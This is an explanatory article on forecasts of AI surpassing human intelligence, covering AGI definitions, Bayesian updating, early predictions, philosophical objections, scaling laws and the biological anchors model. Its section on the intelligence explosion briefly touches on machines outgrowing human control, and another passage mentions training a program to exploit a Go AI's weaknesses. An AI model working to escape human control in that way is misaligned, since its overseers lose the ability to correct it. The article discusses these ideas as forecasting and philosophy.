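# Whether AI will surpass human intelligence, and how researchers who doubted it revised their forecasts

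## What surpassing human intelligence means and how a forecast of it is stated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as reasoning, planning and using language. Researchers have argued since the 1950s, when the field took shape, over whether and when machines will do all of this better than people. Many long thought it was far off or would never happen. Since 2022, several prominent doubters have changed their forecasts to much earlier dates. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the methods behind today's systems. Other doubters have seen the same progress and have not changed their view.

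People who argue about whether AI will surpass human intelligence often conflate three questions: whether it can, when it will, and on how many tasks and by how much. A philosopher who holds that no computer program can truly understand anything denies the possibility, and faster progress does not address that objection. An engineer who says "not for fifty years" accepts the possibility and disputes the date. Breadth is a separate question because a program can beat every human chess player and be useless at everything else.

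In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI field's claims, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026). He denied that human-level AI had arrived, because an expert had guided the work for months. His objection concerns how much a system must do, and how independently, to count as human-level, rather than whether or when AI could reach that level.

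### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could serve wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft uses a cruder measure, under which OpenAI has AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

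Other approaches draw on psychologists' tests. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, give each 10% of the score, and count 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the share of those adults that the system outperforms in each of ten faculties.

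Surveys of AI researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined HLMI as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to exclude tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether HLMI is feasible, not whether it is adopted. Other definitions of HLMI are less demanding. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) applied the term to machines that collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older definition, quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), required only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

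Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI, but respondents to the same survey predicted that it would come decades later.

Superintelligence is a higher threshold than human-level AI. IEEE's reference page *hyper intelligence* defines it in the usual way, as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. How soon it would follow human-level AI is a separate question. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the web report on the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was 10% within two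 years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

Some recent forecasts cover a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Forecasters care about it because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate.

A system can meet some of these definitions but not others. For example, it might prove theorems that no mathematician could, match an educated adult in every other mental task, and be unable to tidy a kitchen.

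| Definition | Does the kitchen count? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No, they leave out motor skills | Passes, if the fault lies only in its body |
| AGI, Burnell and colleagues | Yes, motor control is on their list of abilities | Weak in one faculty |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Only through its share of paid work | Open to argument |
| HLMI, 2019 survey | Yes, but the system may fail a tenth of tasks | Depends on how many other physical tasks it fails |
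| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Yes | Fails |
| FAOL | Yes, cleaning is an occupation | Fails |
| Superintelligence | No | Fails, because it far exceeds people only in mathematics |

Real systems have roughly this profile, except that robots can now sometimes tidy a kitchen. In September 2026, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed a humanoid robot directed by OpenAI's Astra model clearing up a kitchen it had not seen before, though a demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) had concluded in February that robots remained unreliable at parts of kitchen cleaning and typically took three to ten times as long as people. In a November contest of 100 simulated household tasks, a top-ten entry achieved full success 27.3% of the time (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). Researchers had expected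 household chores to be automated before advanced mathematics. In 2023, the respondents of Grace and colleagues gave laundry folding better than even odds within ten years, and put the median date for solving long-standing mathematical problems 27 years away.

Poor motor skill is only part of the reason AI systems struggle with physical tasks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues give marks for interpreting a scene, which is a mental ability, so such failures may lower a system's score even under a definition that ignores motor skill.

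### Neural networks and how developers train them

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations that run through layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number specific to that connection, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The weights start out random, so the output is effectively random too. During training, the computer runs examples through the network and measures how wrong the output is. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. After enough rounds, the network also does well on examples from outside its training data. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. Its abilities are stored in the weights, and its makers often discover what it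 can do only by testing it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A network with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Forecasters like this quantity because they can estimate it for past systems and project it forward.

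A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The right answer is already in the text, so developers can use a large part of the internet without anyone labelling it. They then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

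Much of the later progress comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number with a known answer. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable. Text prediction trains a model to imitate what people wrote, but reinforcement learning rewards only the outcome, so the model can arrive at methods that appear nowhere in its training text. The marks provide little information, though, because one mark may cover thousands of tokens. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce.

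The method also needs a checker, and mathematics has very good ones. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as a programming language that lets a computer verify a mathematical argument. No program can judge as reliably whether an essay is wise or a research question deserves a year's work. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

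A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is consistent with this.

### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. A full timeline assigns a probability to each year, and the running total is the probability that this level of AI will have arrived by then. The median forecast is the year in which the total reaches 50%. The total may never reach 100%, because a forecaster may think there is some chance that this level of AI never arrives.

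Grace and colleagues drew such curves from three points per person. They asked half of their respondents in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probabilities at fixed numbers of years. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. Respondents who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, a difference due to the question format alone.

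Most public forecasts give much less than a full probability curve. "5 to 20 years" gives a range but not the probability that arrival falls within it. A speaker who means 90% must think arrival by year 20 is at least 90% likely, while one who means 50% may think the chance of a longer wait is nearly even. "50% by 2047" gives a single point on the curve, and two people who agree on it may still differ tenfold on the chance of arrival by 2030. "Possibly within a decade" could mean anything from 5% to 60%. In 2023, the survey's average curve would have justified both "possibly within a decade" and "probably not within two decades". Forecasts like these can be compared only if each has a milestone, a starting date and a probability.

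### What a new result should do to a forecast

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. Then a result appears that had a 60% chance of occurring if AGI is that near and a 10% chance if it is further off. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AGI is near in 20 and further off in 80. The result appears in 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, or 20 futures in total. AGI is near in 12 of those 20, so the forecast should rise from 20% to 60%.

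The general rule, Bayes' rule, is easiest in odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In the example, the likelihood ratio is six, so odds of 20 to 80 become 120 to 80, which is a probability of 60%. The strength of the evidence depends only on that ratio. If the result had been 90% likely either way, it would have occurred in 18 of the 20 near futures and 72 of the 80 far ones, and the probability would still be 18 out of 90, or 20%. A result that both sides expected equally should therefore not change anyone's forecast, however impressive it is. The same is true of a surprising result that had a 1% chance on both views, because its ratio is also one.

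If a result does not appear, that is also evidence. In the example, the result is missing from 8 near futures and 72 far ones, so a forecaster who does not see it should lower the probability of a near future from 20% to 10%. Beforehand, that probability has a 20% chance of rising to 60% and an 80% chance of falling to 10%, which averages out at 20%. Anyone who expects to shorten their timeline next year therefore has reason to shorten it today.

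A revised forecast also depends on the probability a person started with. Evidence that multiplies the odds by six raises a 2% forecast to about 11% and a 50% forecast to about 86%, so two people can agree entirely about what a result shows and still have very different forecasts.

More often they disagree about the ratio, which nobody can look up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out after the Riemann proof that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as arguing that the same methods should extend to anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI itself. On that view, the proof was much likelier if AGI is near than if it is far off. Someone who thinks machines could master mathematics, where proofs can be checked perfectly,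 and still be decades from AGI will put the ratio close to one and barely change their forecast.

A second result would raise the forecast from 60% to 90% only if, once the first is known, the second is still six times as likely in a future where AI surpasses human intelligence soon as in one where it does so much later. When two proofs come from the same training method within weeks of each other, the first already makes the second likely in either future, so the second should shift the forecast much less.

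## 1950 to 2011: early predictions of thinking machines and the objections to them

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest dated forecasts of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

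Home computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program could play the game to his standard. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges, helped by a persona that excused its mistakes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, gave better evidence. Interrogators chatted with a person and a program for five minutes and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Turing was right about the hardware, but his date for the program was 14 to 25 years too early, depending on which result one accepts. Passing for human in a short chat is much easier than matching people across most cognitive tasks.

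Other pioneers forecast more than imitation.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965: more likely than not, a machine will far surpass any human at every intellectual activity | 2000 | Missed |
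| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so roughly the 1990s | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine, 1970: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average human | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
| Hans Moravec, 1988: robots with human intelligence will be common | 2038 | Not yet due |

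Some of these forecasts are weaker evidence of overoptimism than they look. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Writers often date Simon's forecast about work to 1965, but he had made it by 1960. In the same passage, he predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. He meant that machines would be able to do everything, not that they would do everything more cheaply than people, so he was forecasting something less than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Minsky said the *Life* reporter had made up the 1970 quotation, and the article carelessly gave Turing's first name as "Ronald". The 1967 forecast is definitely Minsky's.

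Not everyone in the field agreed with the famous optimists. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. One chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 correctly chose more than 50.

The optimists had expected a few general principles to explain all intelligent behaviour, and thought they could find them by studying chess as well as anything else. Programs that worked on small problems then failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. With 30 options at each step, looking three steps ahead means checking 27,000 sequences, and looking ten ahead means checking about 600 trillion. By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly in expert systems, programs that applied specialists'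 rules to one narrow job. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second, and predicted that a supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Both milestones came early, the second with graphics cards sold in 2017, but robots with human intelligence did not come with them. Like Turing, Moravec forecast the hardware well but could not infer from this when anyone would know how to program it.

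### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Moravec's paradox is that tasks hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

He explained it by evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Brains therefore perform the enormous calculations needed for perception without feeling any effort, but struggle with algebra, which takes very little calculation. The old skills are also unconscious, so nobody could write down the rules for a programmer to copy. Others had noticed part of the pattern earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, remarked in 1961 that computers found long calculations easy but not pattern recognition or judgment. Simon predicted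 in 1960 that work in rough, unpredictable surroundings would be among the jobs people kept longest.

The paradox makes progress uneven, because how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to when machines will do it. Learning from examples has since made perception much easier for machines, but household robots in 2026 still lag far behind AI systems that do mathematics. Evolution may not be the whole reason, since developers also have far more text to train on than recordings of robots at work. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the task that is hardest for them, whereas a superhuman AI researcher could arrive before robots can reliably handle dishes.

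### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, gave a reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit that condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes it.

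Good's dates were guesses, and he moved them. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had settled on 1994, give or take ten years. His argument does not depend on the dates. The philosopher David Chalmers restated it as three premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
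3. If there is that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. All three steps hold only if nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a simulation that behaves like a person counts as human-level AI. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that evolution may almost always fail to produce intelligence. Intelligent observers exist only on planets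 where it succeeded, so human existence does not show that the process is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that this weakened the evolutionary argument and gave that argument a secondary role.

The case for the second premise is that developers can usually improve a method that works. Having children is an exception, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. But the makers of a learning program can improve it or train it for longer. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design something smarter. Chalmers answered that machine learning doesn't require such knowledge, and today's neural networks support his answer.

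Chalmers thought the third premise raised the hardest question. It assumes that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately more intelligent successor. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. The AI researcher Drew McDermott denied the premise because he expected such a limit. Chalmers replied that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence, but he admitted that he had no conclusive argument. The philosopher Jesse Prinz attacked the "if nothing stops it" condition, arguing that humanity would probably be destroyed first, which is compatible with all three premises.

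### Objections of principle

The best-known critics deny the first premise, but for different reasons. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose deny that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. John Searle accepts that it could but denies that the result would have a mind.

Dreyfus, a philosopher, began criticizing AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols, and he argued that human skill does not work that way. For example, a driver might follow the rule "brake when the car in front brakes". The rule has exceptions for ice, or for a lorry close behind, and the driver needs another rule to decide which exceptions matter now. That rule has exceptions too, and so on without end, so something other than rules must settle what is relevant. In his view, an experienced driver sees what the situation calls for and cannot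 turn that skill into instructions.

Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in a particular way. A neural network that learns to drive from examples runs on a digital computer and follows exact rules of arithmetic, but none of those rules is about driving. Chalmers pointed out that Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a mechanical system of this less rule-bound kind. Dreyfus's objection was therefore a good reason to expect the early programs to fail, but not to rule out thinking machines.

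Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had made in 1961. The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct, for each such system, a sentence G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system could prove G, it would prove something false. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

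If some program captured everything a mathematician can establish, the mathematician could examine the program, construct its sentence G and see that G is true. But the program cannot prove G, so it would not capture everything the mathematician can establish. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation, and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

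The weak step in Lucas's argument is the claim that a mathematician can see that G is true. That follows only if the program is consistent, and a mathematician cannot assume this about a program as complicated as a mind, because people make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. Turing had answered a version of the argument in 1950 by pointing out that logicians had proved limits on machines, but nobody had proved that people are free of similar ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that Lucas also tacitly treated a real program as a perfect reasoner that derives everything its axioms imply, when it may be more like a fallible person.

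Chalmers noted that even if Penrose is right about the brain, people could try to build a machine that uses the same physical processes. A machine also does not have to settle its own Gödel sentence to surpass people at science or engineering. An AI system helped find the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though the proof is written in Lean, a formal language of the kind Gödel's theorem covers.

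Searle, a philosopher, argued in 1980 that running the right program cannot be enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shape and copies out the symbols the book prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program also just manipulates symbols by their shape. Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that if the man memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese.

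Philosophers still disagree about who won that exchange, but the outcome doesn't affect what machines can do. Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, so even if his argument is sound, a machine could match people at every task without understanding anything. Chalmers set the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Armstrong and Sotala did derive a weak prediction from it, suggesting that someone convinced by Searle may expect a program to have more trouble seeming conscious than a machine based on a modified human brain. The argument doesn't require this, though, because the man in the room could also give convincing answers about feelings.

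### What the failed predictions imply

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead: 21 of the 62 attributed to experts, and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

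That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" entries came from a column recording how each forecaster had reached a date, and Good and Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and this time the groups differed. The share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The data are thin, but every group except the last still favored dates about twenty years ahead.

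These predictions are not a fair sample of what informed people believed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that optimists are more likely to enter the field, and that people are more likely to publish forecasts with short timelines than long ones. Muehlhauser found that only five of the 65 forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, so the field's reputation for early hype is based on the forecasts of very few people.

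Still, each year without human-level AI was evidence against its arriving by any given later date. Suppose that in 1950 someone gave a 50% chance to its arriving by 2050, spread evenly over the century, and 50% to its arriving later or never. By 2010, the years covering 30 of the first 50 percentage points had passed. That left 20 points for arrival by 2050 and 50 for later or never, so the chance of arrival by 2050 should have fallen to 20 out of 70, or about 29%. This is a large drop, but 29% is still far from zero. The chance for each remaining year before 2050 rose from 0.5% to 0.7%.

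The early failures give the most reason to doubt later forecasts that rely on the same reasoning, such as one that projects computing power and assumes the programs will follow. They give much less reason to doubt a forecast based on what working systems can already do, because the early forecasters had almost no such evidence. They also don't support a confident forecast of a late date, since pessimists get just as little feedback. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much wider uncertainty in both directions. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict, because the solution depended on an unknown insight.

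In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat above one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

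## 2012 to 2021: deep learning and forecasts based on computing power

In 2012, two years after Chalmers wrote that nobody was close to the right algorithms, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest using a training method known since the 1980s. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million weights on two graphics cards for about six days. The network's five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The training method had mainly needed more data and faster chips, and the network's success began the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

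Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks. They could do so without changing their minds about human-level AI, because naming objects in photographs is a narrow task. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misname a picture. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by nearly the same procedure the contest had used, and found that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the contest's photographs.

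In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, too many for the kind of search that had won at chess. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a few lines of play. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, had guessed in 2014 that such a win was ten years away. Yudkowsky had long argued that general methods would go far without special engineering for each subject, but he admitted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that systems from AlphaGo to GPT-3 had gone even further than he expected.

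Skeptics answered that Go has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, while most human work has none of these. Anyone who already expected machines to master board games long before anything else had little reason to revise their forecast. Go programs also had unexpected weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program much stronger than any human. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training a second program to exploit the first one's mistakes.

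GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was harder to dismiss as narrow. It had 175 billion weights and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input. Its design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, released a year earlier with 1.5 billion weights, so most of the improvement came from scale. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were unimpressed. They gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. Later models easily avoid that mistake, but this does not settle whether they understand the story.

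### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gave a name to the argument that divided these researchers. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had outperformed other methods "by a large margin". Researchers program in human expertise because it is one of the few ways to get better results from a fixed amount of computation. But computation gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Programs built around expertise then stop improving, while those based on search and learning continue to improve. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

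If Sutton was right, human-level AI might depend mostly on the price of computation, which people can forecast, rather than on an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) disagreed with Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers had moved human ingenuity to a different place rather than removed it. People designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and they collected and labelled the photographs. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Progress in language since 2019 supports Sutton's view, because one general design now does work that once needed many specialised programs, but Brooks was right that people still choose the design and the data. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asked which problems are similar enough to search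 and learning for the lesson to apply, a question neither essay settles.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on what more computation buys. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If developers choose the best model size for their budget, the fitted law is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

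where L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. In the units Kaplan's team used, a loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5%. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.78 and raise that probability to 16.8%.

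These gains were small for the money but predictable. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The formula cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and later versions add a minimum loss.

Kaplan's team underestimated how much training data should grow with computing power. They advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computing power. Developers now often use even more data per weight than Hoffmann's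 team recommended, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

A lower loss is not enough to predict which abilities a model will have. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got two-digit sums right about half the time and almost always failed at harder ones. The full model got every two-digit sum and 80% of three-digit sums right. It had used about 13 times as much compute, which by Kaplan's formula should lower the loss by 12%, but no one could infer from that figure that the model would be able to add three-digit numbers.

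Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that such jumps are partly due to strict marking, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises from 17% to 77%. Progress that looks sudden may therefore have been gradual, but forecasters still need to know how accurate the model will be at each step, and the loss does not measure this.

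### The biological anchors model

Scaling laws let forecasters estimate how more compute would change the loss, but not how much compute human-level AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, tried to estimate that amount from biology in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The report forecast transformative AI, which is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described it as AI that makes the world economy double every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

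*Biological Anchors* (2022), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the main steps of Cotra's forecast. Cotra first estimated how much computation the brain performs. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one arithmetic operation, so the total is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. She assumed that AI would be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she raised the estimate to 10¹⁶.

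A network that runs at this speed would have about 10¹⁵ weights, several thousand times as many as GPT-3. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. The estimate depends heavily on the horizon, which is how long the model must work before it can learn whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting a word but could be years for running a company. She did not know which horizon was right, so she made estimates for three, and added three more based on other biological quantities.

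| Anchor | Operations to train, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has units of information | 10³³ | 10% |

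The weights add up to 90%, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The evolution figure is the product of 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal, which assumes that all of them were tiny worms. The human lifetime figure is now the easiest to reject, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and GPT-4 was not transformative.

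Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to be $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years until it reached 1% of national income. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In surveys from the same period, AI researchers also predicted human-level AI around the middle of the century.

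A simplified version of the calculation uses one anchor, 10³³ operations, and assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years. By 2025 the requirement has fallen to 2.5 × 10³² operations, about 600,000 times the 4 × 10²⁶ that $1 billion buys that year. Better algorithms, lower prices and higher spending then shrink this gap by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so the training becomes affordable in 2040. Cotra's full model gave a later date partly because it used a wide range of values for each anchor.

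If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, instead of about 1.3 times, and nothing else changes, the shortfall in 2025 is a factor of only about 10,000 and shrinks by a factor of 5.6 each year. This one change in assumptions makes the training affordable in 2030, ten years earlier.

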